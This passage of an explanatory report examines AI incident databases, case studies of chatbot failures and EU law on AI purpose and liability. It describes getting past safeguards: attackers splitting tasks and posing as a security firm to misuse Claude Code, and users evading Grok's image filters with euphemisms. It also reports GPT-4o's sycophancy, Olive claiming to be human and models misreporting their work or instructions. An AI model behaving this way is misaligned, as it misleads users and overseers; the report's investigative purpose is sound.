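| Malicious actors and misuse | 43% | 8% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 13% | 30% |

About half of the incidents in the second row remained after the matching, but only about 4 per cent of those in the first. The main reason is that people who misuse AI, such as voice-cloning fraudsters, are not usually companies that file accounts with the SEC, and news reports may not name the supplier of the software they used. For 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents, the records named no organisation that had supplied or used the system. By contrast, when a car's driver assistance fails, the headline usually names the manufacturer. The matching also removed private companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the SEC's records except Alphabet, Google's parent.

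A builder who looked only at AI incidents involving listed companies would conclude that misuse hardly matters, but one who read all the news might think it is the main danger. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many applications have malicious builders. Most of these crimes probably involve general tools, such as image and voice generators, that were made by someone other than the criminal.

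The risk labels also don't always separate deliberate harm from accidents. In April 2026 hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to the hackers' own email addresses. This was a deliberate attack on an application much like the refund assistant, but the study classes it as a security vulnerability, which is in neither row of the table. Elsewhere, Allmendinger and colleagues group such attacks with false information and unreliable performance as "system failures", which make up 42 per cent of the matched incidents.

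### Used as intended, but intended to harm

The codebook has a separate label for whether harm arose from a system's intended use or from misuse, and in the second case whether the culprit was the deployer, a user or a third party. For the refund assistant, it would work roughly like this:

| What happened | Label |
|---|---|
| The assistant quotes the wrong deadline to an honest customer | Intended use |
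| The shop uses the assistant to collect customers' incomes for a moneylender | Misuse by the deployer |
| A customer uses the assistant to write threatening letters | Misuse by a user |
| An outsider's forged receipt makes the assistant pay out | Misuse by a third party |

The codebook has no option for misuse by the builder. It defines a system's purpose mainly by what its maker presents it as being for, and classifies a harmful use by whether it fits that purpose. An app made only to create fake nude pictures of real people therefore counts as used within its purpose when somebody uses it as advertised, and so does a chatbot built in good faith that gives a wrong answer. The fake bank help desk would probably count as misuse, because its maker presents it as a help desk, but the data would record the fraudster as a deployer who had misused a legitimate kind of product.

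The label can show whether people used systems as advertised, but not whether the advertised use was harmless. The released data set has a column for the label, but the paper reports no totals and no separate figure for how well the labellers agreed on misuse. It does report that in most fraud cases whose kind of risk was missing from the companies' filings, a user or third party had misused the system, for instance to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook.

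Under the codebook, a fake political video counts as deliberate influence if a campaign, state or named group made or spread it. A single fake whose source nobody has identified counts as false information, which the codebook defines as involving no intention to deceive. Somebody presumably made the video on purpose, but it is left out of the malicious category because nobody found out who was responsible. Other incidents may be in the malicious category on weak evidence, since the codebook accepts harms that are only alleged in a lawsuit or complaint.

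### What "intentional" means in the MIT tracker

The MIT AI Risk Repository, whose categories Allmendinger and colleagues borrowed, runs its own AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to label the incidents in the AI Incident Database. It labels about half of them as intentionally caused. Malicious actors are the largest group, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

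That half is not comparable with the 43 per cent, because the tracker uses the Repository's broad definition of "intentional", which covers any expected harm. The AI Incident Database publishes one set of these labels for 988 incidents: 416 intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 other. Only 283 incidents are in the category of malicious actors and misuse, so at least 133 of the intentional incidents, nearly a third, involved some other kind of risk, such as discrimination or loss of privacy.

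The cause labels attribute 281 incidents mainly to humans and 8 to something other than a human or AI. At least 127 of the intentional incidents must therefore have AI as their main cause. An investigator can't tell from the "intentional" label whether a person meant harm, because the label also applies to the behaviour of software.

In this set of 988 incidents, 42 per cent are intentional, whereas the figure was 51 per cent of roughly 1,200 incidents in an earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. Newer incidents explain part of the difference, because malicious actors accounted for 35 per cent of all incidents in that edition but 57 per cent of those from 2025. They probably don't explain all of it, because if the smaller set were an older version of the same collection, about nine in ten of the added incidents would have to be intentional. More likely, some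 of the older incidents were also relabelled.

There is still little evidence that the labels are accurate. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts labelled ten incidents, agreed on the right answers, and compared these with the labels from eight models. On questions of cause, every model matched the agreed answers more often than the two experts had initially matched each other. But that score combines intent with two other questions. One of these asks whether the harm came before or after release, and the answer is the same for about 97 per cent of the incidents in the database. The models could therefore score well without being good at judging intent.

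### Why a count is not a failure rate

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from incident databases alone, because they don't show how much an application is used or what share of harms gets recorded. For example, recorded incidents with shopping assistants could double from 50 to 100 in a year while their use grows from one billion conversations to four billion. If the same share of harms is recorded in both years, the rate of harm per conversation has halved. If journalists have lost interest and the share recorded has also halved, the rate of harm hasn't changed.

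Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many conversations a US user had sought support and a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. A program searching the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Three of the twelve described safety tests, and three more were composite reports covering many people, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The program's estimate for 2025 ranged from about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations. Both the sixfold rise in entries and the far larger rise implied by this estimate depend heavily on what people chose to publish.

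They recommend estimating the trends in use and harm separately, then comparing them. If the plausible range for either is wider than a factor of 100 and experts can't narrow it, they advise giving no answer rather than printing a chart that suggests one. Comparing years also helps only if reporting habits stay the same, which is doubtful given the attention chatbots have attracted since 2022.

News reports mostly cover sudden, dramatic events in the English-speaking press's view and large, well-known companies, so quiet failures rarely appear. If the refund assistant wrongly refuses 400 people £40 each, most will give up and no newspaper will hear of it. The shop has the records but little reason to publish them. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents in their filings.

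McGregor founded the AI Incident Database in the hope that companies would share their failures as airlines do. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor concedes that after eight years they largely haven't, and attributes much of this silence to the law. A company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to give it to the victim's lawyers. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA warns that even the voluntary reports it collects from the aviation industry cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen in total.

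A builder can still use the databases as a source of test cases. Whatever the failure rate, the Meta incident alone justifies checking whether the refund assistant will send a refund to a new bank account just because a customer asks politely.

### What a model provider can see

News reports also rarely contain enough evidence to establish what someone intended. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator would want after an AI agent causes harm: logs of the agent's activity, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. Public databases usually lack this material because reporting is voluntary and the details are sensitive. A model provider may hold much of it for customers who run the model on the provider's computers.

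In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign largely through its programming tool, Claude Code. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Its operators divided the work into small tasks and told the model that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing. Many of the requests would have looked ordinary from such a firm, since honest testers also search networks for weaknesses.

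Anthropic said that the sustained activity eventually triggered its detection systems. It then spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, closed the accounts and notified affected organisations. The choice of targets is especially good evidence of intent, and it could not have come from testing the model. An honest security firm has permission from the organisations it tests, and an investigator can ask them whether they gave it.

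The campaign also had a problem with conformity, since the spies' AI tool sometimes invented things, as it can for other users. According to Anthropic, the model sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work.

Security researchers outside Anthropic complained that they couldn't verify its account. The company had not published the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders normally use to look for the same group. Outsiders therefore couldn't independently check who was responsible or whether AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, as Anthropic estimated. Anthropic also had an interest in making its models look powerful and its monitoring effective. A provider may have good reasons to withhold details, such as protecting victims or not helping attackers, but readers then have to rely mostly on its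 word.

OpenAI also publishes reports on accounts it has closed for misuse. Such reports from providers cover only people who were caught, so a longer report next year could mean either more misuse or better detection. They also leave out criminals who run open models themselves.

Builders of ordinary applications can rarely look across accounts in this way. Suppose a thief sends the same forged receipt for a kettle to the refund assistants of 50 shops. Each shop sees one odd receipt, which could be a customer's honest mistake. If all 50 shops rent the same model, its provider could find 50 nearly identical receipts in one afternoon, if its contracts let it keep and compare them. But the provider can't see the shops' order records, so it doesn't know whether anyone bought the kettle. To establish fraud, somebody has to combine the provider's matching receipts with the shops' order records.

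The builder can prepare for this by keeping the uploaded receipts, the tool calls, the account behind each request and the version of the system prompt in use, for as long as privacy rules allow. The chat transcript alone would show a customer asking for £40 and an assistant agreeing, but not that the same bank account had received eleven other refunds that week.

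## Case reports: finding out whether a failure was deliberate

When an application fails in public, its builder rarely publishes such complete records, so outsiders have to work out the cause from screenshots, company statements and sometimes the findings of a tribunal or regulator. In five well-known cases between 2022 and 2026, they established what the application did and usually found a plausible cause, but learned much less about what anyone intended.

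### Air Canada's refund rule

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that the airline offered reduced fares to bereaved travellers, and that people who had "already travelled" could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, which was on a page the chatbot's reply had linked to, excluded claims made after the trip.

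In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia compared the chatbot's reply with the airline's policy page and ordered the airline to pay. The page is good evidence of the rule Air Canada intended, but nobody established why the chatbot gave a different one. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the tribunal did not need to know this to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care.

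*AI Gone Wild*, by the law firm Manatt, says the chatbot "fabricated" the rule. This guess may be right, but Moffatt used the chatbot about three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when many companies' chatbots still chose from replies that people had written. The reply gave an exact deadline and named a real refund form. An outdated rule or a careless sentence in a script would explain this at least as well as a language model's invention. If Air Canada had kept logs of other customers asking the same question, identical replies would have pointed to a script.

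Nothing in the decision suggests that the airline planted the false rule, although the airline did gain from it, since the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full price. When Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot in February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't pay the difference, but its refusal doesn't show that it planned the mistake.

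The tribunal made two arithmetic mistakes. It added ticket prices of $794.98 and $845.38 and got $1,630.36, which is $10 too low. It then made another $10 mistake when calculating one of the reduced fares. Both mistakes favoured Air Canada, so Moffatt received $650.88 in damages instead of $670.88, but they don't show that the tribunal was on the airline's side.

One boundary test could have caught the chatbot's fault by asking, "I have already flown. Can I still claim the bereavement fare?" The airline could also have checked whether each reply agreed with the page it linked to, which would have worked even if no tester had thought of that question.

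### Olive's mother

On 12 February 2026, a customer of the Australian supermarket Woolworths described phoning to reschedule a delivery and reaching Olive, the company's AI assistant. Olive asked for a date of birth and then, according to the customer's account in CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns*, "started rambling about how its mother was born in the same year". Other customers complained of banter and fake typing sounds. AFP's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* quotes someone whose mother heard Olive insist it was a real person and talk about remembering its own mother's angry voice.

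Woolworths told AFP that a human employee had written the replies about birthdays in which its chatbot, Olive, talked about its mother. The replies sounded like a language model's inventions, and The Robin Report's *Woolworths’ Chatbot Went Rogue* blamed machine learning and wrote that the chatbot had "conjured up" the mother. In a statement to the news site Crikey, which The Sizzle quotes, Woolworths said that a team member wrote the replies "several years ago" as a more personal way for Olive to connect with customers. The company removed them after the complaints.

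The only direct evidence for this explanation is the company's own statement, but the customers' reports support it. More than one person heard about a relative born in the same year, and OverSixty reports that the line appears to follow whenever a customer gives a birthdate. A fixed script would produce that pattern. A model generating the line itself could produce it too, but the details would probably vary more from call to call.

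The company's account concerns replies about birthdays, which doesn't seem to explain the angry voice or the claim to be a real person. It also doesn't explain why customers complained in early 2026 about lines that were several years old. Olive began in 2018 as a chatbot on the Woolworths website, and a joke that seemed harmless there may be unsettling when spoken on the phone. That is only a guess, but it could be checked against the company's records of when the line first went into the phone service.

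If Woolworths is right, somebody wrote the line on purpose and Olive said it as written. The application would then have passed verification but failed validation, since customers who wanted to move a delivery didn't want to hear about Olive's family. The stated aim was friendly, but it is harder to say whether the employee also hoped callers would take Olive for a person. That matters more for judging the company than the odd wording does.

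Testing the components separately would have shown whether the script or the model produced the remarks about Olive's mother. A tester could have switched the model off and given Olive a birthdate, or searched the scripted replies for the word "mother". If Woolworths had blamed the model, it might have rewritten the model's instructions or rented a different model, and Olive would have kept talking about its mother.

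### ChatGPT's flattering update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, to make better use of users' feedback, memory and recent data, and to give it a more intuitive personality. The new version was also sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It could encourage anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied.

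OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had criticised that post as "relatively thin". He welcomed the longer account that followed, and Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared it to a good report on a service outage. That longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before the release:

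| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough to catch flattery |
| Safety tests | No failure mentioned | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The measures did not show flattery in enough detail |
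| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process | OpenAI had discussed the risk but not yet turned its research into a release test |

Some of the experts worried about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between good scores and this vague impression, and it now says that choosing the scores was "the wrong call".

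OpenAI had tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. One change rewarded the model for the kind of reply that users gave a thumbs-up, and people often like replies that agree with them. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements. It could test the explanation by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and comparing how much the versions flatter people.

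The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so the trial partly tested the model on what the company had just trained it to get. A more flattering model would probably do better on both. A shop would make the same mistake if it trained its refund assistant on customer ratings and then used those ratings to check whether the assistant followed the refund rules.

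The sycophancy was probably a careless accident. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The company finished the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began restoring the old version on Monday. That was quick, given that users had seemed to like the new version in the trial. But public ridicule also gave OpenAI good reason to hurry, so the speed is only moderate evidence of what it had intended before the release. By its own account, the company knew about the risk, had no release test for it, and went ahead after some of its experts had expressed doubts.

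Since then OpenAI has promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when nobody can measure them exactly. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early. It didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It now says it will announce even subtle changes, which should help builders decide when to rerun their tests.

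The missing test is not hard to write. A tester can submit the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's and once as a rival's, and compare the model's assessments. If the model praises the plan only when it is presented as the user's, the tester can identify the fault without an agreed measure of how warm a reply should be.

### Grok and South Africa

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

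xAI posted an explanation the next day. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that this broke its policies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI also said that the change had bypassed its usual review.

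Outsiders could confirm some of this because the replies were public. The pattern fits a changed prompt well, since one subject suddenly appeared in answers to people who had nothing in common except the instructions Grok received before their questions. Outsiders couldn't confirm the exact time of the change, the wording of the instruction, who wrote it, or that it was unauthorised. xAI investigated itself and named nobody. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide'* notes that the company also didn't say what had happened to the people involved.

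If the statement is accurate, the person who changed the prompt acted deliberately and the company didn't want the change. The incident would then be both misuse by an insider and a failure of control by the company. The person may not have intended the full result, because someone who wants to spread a political message has little reason to attach it to baseball statistics. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said of a later incident that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts, so an instruction can have effects that its author didn't plan.

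Calling the change "unauthorised" means only that it broke the company's procedure. Employees can break a procedure against their managers' wishes or because a manager wants something done quickly. There is no public evidence that a manager asked for this change, but a log of edits to the prompt wouldn't rule it out, because it would show which account made the change and not who asked for it. An investigator would need to read the messages from the days before and interview the people who could approve such a change.

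The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February. So by May the company had reason to know that an employee could change Grok's instructions without approval. This is little evidence of whether xAI wanted the May change, but it makes the missing safeguard harder to excuse.

Asking Grok did not help. According to eWeek, the broadcaster CNBC got a reply from Grok denying that anyone had programmed it to promote such claims, but xAI later contradicted this in its statement. A model's account of its own instructions is another output that those instructions may have shaped.

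xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, and BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports a pledge to publish every Grok system prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. Publication lets outsiders follow later changes, provided that the published prompt is the one in use. It can't show them what the prompt contained on 14 May.

Twenty ordinary questions about sport or cooking would have revealed the fault in a minute, but a person who avoids the review can also avoid its tests. Without relying on that person's cooperation, the software can block a prompt's release until a second employee approves it, and an automatic monitor can ask the live service the same questions every few minutes and alert someone when the answers change.

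### Grok's image editor

The next case involved far more harm, and some of the people who caused it were outside the company. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Users were soon using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children without their consent.

Some press reports put the number of sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January at 1.8 million, whereas the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million, including more than 23,000 of children. Both figures appear in the most detailed investigation so far, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The regulator takes no position on the exact total, but notes that the companies did not deny that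 such images were present.

X Corp., which runs the social network, and its sister company xAI blamed users. They told the regulator that they had never intended Grok to make such pictures, that xAI's rules forbade pornographic depictions of real people, and that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, holding the companies accountable for what the tool made because they had developed it, hosted it and offered it to users as part of a business. The regulator accepted that they had a legitimate interest in offering an image editor, but found that they had released it without properly assessing the risks or building strong enough safeguards, a finding that holds whether or not they wanted the pictures.

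The companies' risk assessments were the best evidence of what they had foreseen. xAI had written that its technology could be used to generate realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, so it can't claim the misuse was unforeseen. But it rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk given its existing safeguards, and did not consider that many people might make them at once. It also didn't assess the @Grok account separately, arguing that the account was only another way to reach the same image tool. But pictures from the account appeared in public threads by default, unlike those from Grok's own app.

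X Corp.'s assessment covered an older image model, Aurora. In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with a model that better preserved a person's face, which makes fake pictures of that person more convincing and more harmful. X Corp. updated its assessment in March 2026, after the scandal.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) goes further than the Canadian regulator. She argues that Grok's safeguards "were not missing by accident" and that the company removed them or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She notes that none of the three yearly risk reports X had produced under EU law mentioned Grok as a risk, and cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. These facts are good evidence that safety had a low priority, but weaker evidence that anyone wanted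 these particular pictures, since a company in a hurry would have left the same gaps.

A stronger accusation may come from a court case. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that a former engineer is suing xAI, claiming that it fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok. If he proved that he had warned the company about sexualised pictures before December, that would show it went ahead despite a specific warning. So far his claim is an allegation, and his concerns may have been about something else.

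Users deliberately asked for each of these pictures, but the design explains why there were so many. Anyone on X could alter a stranger's photograph with a click and a sentence, then post the result where the stranger's friends could see it. The research group AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in more than half of a sample of Grok's images from the last week of December. In a sample from 13 and 14 January, after xAI had tightened the safeguards on the @Grok account and limited its image tool to paying users, the share was close to 10 per cent. Minimal clothing is a rough measure, and some users may have lost interest or become afraid of the police, but such a large fall in about two weeks suggests that the design mattered a lot.

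There is also a record of what the companies did after the warning. On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls, and the companies say they began investigating that day. They restricted the @Grok account on 8 January and Grok's other versions on 14 January. The regulator called this late and insufficient. In March, X Corp. reported that violations had fallen by about half, but did not give the starting number. The companies agreed to most of the regulator's recommendations, including yearly outside audits, but rejected its recommendation to suspend the image tool until they could show that the safeguards worked.

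Canada's case was therefore unresolved when the regulator published its findings in June 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, when the British media regulator narrowed it to the company's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had not yet issued provisional findings. The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December, according to Vergnolle.

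The missing check was red teaming of the whole product before the button went live. Testers could have used photographs of consenting adults and asked for the forbidden edits, first plainly and then indirectly. A filter that looks for words in the request will miss a request for a bikini made of dental floss, so testers would also have needed to check whether anything examined the finished picture. Repeating these tests through the @Grok account would have shown that every failure there appeared in public.

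### What each kind of record can show

The records that helped in these cases differ in what they can establish:

| Record | What it can show | In the five cases |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | What changed, and when | xAI described the May change but published no log |
| Access records | Whose account made or approved a change | Nobody outside xAI has seen them |
| Internal tests and risk assessments | What the company knew before release | OpenAI described its testers' doubts; the Canadian regulator described xAI's risk assessment |
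| Public statements | What the company claims to want, or what it says happened | Air Canada's policy page; Woolworths' account of the old script |
| Conduct after a warning | What the company will tolerate once it knows | OpenAI withdrew its update within days; xAI kept its image tool running |

A company's statement is stronger evidence if it was made before anyone complained, as Air Canada's policy page and OpenAI's Model Spec were. Woolworths and xAI explained themselves when they already had a reason to prefer one explanation, though their accounts may still be true. Woolworths' account is easier to believe because its customers' reports match a script, and because Woolworths blamed its own staff when people were ready to blame the technology. xAI also blamed an insider, but that explanation protected the company from the more damaging suspicion that it had wanted the change.

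Internal assessments can be even better evidence, because a company that writes down a risk creates a record that others may later use against it. But companies can avoid this by writing nothing down. xAI's poor assessment revealed more about what it had foreseen than X's silence about Grok in its European reports, but it would be wrong to think better of a company because it assessed less. An investigator who finds no assessment should ask whose job it was to make one, and whether anyone decided against it.

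Questioning a chatbot repeatedly could have helped identify the cause, for instance by showing whether Olive always used the same words. Change logs and access records can narrow the cause further, to a particular edit by a particular account. Establishing motive usually requires the messages people wrote to each other at the time, which none of these companies has published.

These cases also don't show how often failures are deliberate. All five became public because the results were bizarre, offensive or costly enough that somebody posted a screenshot or went to a tribunal. Case reports can help an investigator judge how strongly a particular record points to intent, but the starting odds, such as the one dishonest shop in 100 assumed earlier, have to come from another source.

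A company's conduct after a warning is the easiest of these records for outsiders to check, because the dates are usually public. It can't show what the company wanted before the warning, but it limits the excuses the company can make afterwards. In the last week of December 2025, xAI could still say that it had underestimated the problem. By the time it refused to suspend the image tool, it had received a regulator's account of the harm, so it was choosing to leave the tool on.

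## How the law treats purpose, foreseeable misuse and effect

Many laws that cover AI applications depend on what a company wrote about its product, what it could have foreseen, or what the product did. These are all easier to prove than what somebody privately wanted, which courts and regulators often don't have to establish.

### Purpose on paper

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates many AI systems by their "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use that the system's provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The provider is normally the system's builder, not the company that trained the model. A shop that has an assistant built for it and runs it under its own name can also count as the provider.

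A regulator can therefore establish a program's purpose by reading the listed documents. A builder who advertises a program for sorting job applications can't escape the rules on recruitment software by claiming to have meant something else. The definition is much less useful against the fake bank help desk, since everything its builder publishes describes an ordinary help desk. His system prompt would show the real purpose, but it isn't among the listed documents unless he includes it in the technical documentation. The police would have to pursue him for fraud.

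The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This covers careless use as well as malicious use. If a program is meant only to give advice, according to its manual, but busy staff will obviously accept its suggestions unread, that is foreseeable misuse.

A system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. Under Article 9, builders of high-risk systems must evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and test the system before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Singapore's kit recommends much the same, but as voluntary guidance.

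These duties haven't started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Most systems on the market before the date that applies to them will be exempt until their design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether a new version of a rented model would count.

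### Objective or effect

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some kinds of manipulation whether or not anyone can prove the aim behind them. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

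The words "or the effect" could help regulators deal with the companion apps whose chatbots make users feel guilty about leaving. A regulator could run a trial comparing what users do after a guilt trip and after a plain goodbye, without searching for a manager's instructions as proof of intent.

However, the word "purposefully" makes intention relevant again. A company could argue that its model picked up guilt trips from romantic fiction and that nobody chose the technique. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes at its start) states that intent to cause significant harm isn't required, but that doesn't fully answer this argument. The requirement of significant harm is another obstacle. Twenty more minutes of conversation probably wouldn't qualify, but keeping someone in a mental-health crisis from seeking help might.

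### Purpose or missing safeguards

The clearest and newest rule on unintended but predictable harm is an EU ban introduced after the scandal over Grok's image editor. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual material of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and the Omnibus sets different tests for companies that supply these systems and companies that use them.

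A supplier breaks the rule if making such material is the system's intended purpose. It also does so if two conditions hold together:

- The system's design makes the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

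A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. A deployer who makes it by accident does not break the rule, and neither does one who lawfully uses a system whose supplier neglected the safeguards.

Under the safeguards test, a supplier's safeguards have to account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, so the supplier can't simply blame "adversarial users", as X Corp. and xAI did. The supplier's response to a warning is also part of the legal test.

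The Omnibus gives no failure rate for "reproducible", so testers will have to decide what it means. One forbidden picture in ten attempts surely qualifies, though one in a million presumably doesn't. A recital treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Three hundred tests without a failure wouldn't demonstrate much for an image tool with a million requests a day, since it could still make almost 10,000 forbidden pictures daily. Testing for child abuse material is also legally risky. Another recital allows legitimate red teaming, but this depends on a defence in national law, so testers need legal advice before they start.

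The EU's ban on intimate material covers only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so an ordinary bikini picture probably falls outside it, though privacy law may still apply. The Grok pictures that led to the ban included fake images of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report.

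Enforcement is also a problem, even when a site's purpose is easy to prove. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). "Undressing" websites advertise what they do, but UA.News cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular in the EU were still accessible on the first day of the ban. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators.

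### Changing a system's purpose

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that only uses an AI system becomes legally responsible for it as a provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The shop would do this if it started using its refund assistant to judge which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, because that is a listed high-risk use. Once the high-risk rules apply, the shop would have to meet the provider's duties, including risk assessment and testing.

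CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of a company whose staff use Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot, to screen job applications, although Microsoft's terms forbid it. A lawyer quoted in the article calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because companies may become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. This worry seems fair, particularly when one employee does this without telling anyone.

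The Omnibus requires the original provider to help such companies by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving them access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In the Copilot example, such a ban could leave the company with a provider's duties but without the information it needs to carry them out.

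### What model providers must tell builders

Builders of ordinary applications have a more modest right to information. Article 53 of the Act requires model providers to give builders documentation that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and to keep it up to date. It must cover, among other things:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the provider's rules on acceptable use
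- the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the technical means for building it into an application
- the type and origin of the training data, where applicable

Model providers can protect trade secrets, and most free, open-source models are exempt. Providers must also record how they tested the model and what they found, but that record is for regulators who ask for it. A builder may therefore learn how much text a model can take in, but not how often it made up a refund policy in tests.

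Builders of high-risk systems will be in a stronger position because the Omnibus requires them and their model suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the builders need to comply. For other builders, the documentation is only a starting point for choosing tests.

### Liability without fault

Regulators mainly enforce these rules, but The Brussels Times reports that individuals and organisations can also enforce the bans on intimate imagery and child abuse material directly in court. In the EU, someone who has already suffered harm may be able to get compensation without proving bad intent or carelessness.

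The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the rules on defective products and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. The directive treats the developer of software, including AI systems, as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* notice. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

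If a doctor relies on an imaginary treatment that a dictation program wrote into a medical record, and the patient becomes seriously ill, the program's builder can be liable even if it tested the program thoroughly. The company that supplied the model can be liable too if the model was defective and caused the defect in the program. The patient doesn't need to know which company made the mistake, and a company that pays may be able to recover the money from the other.

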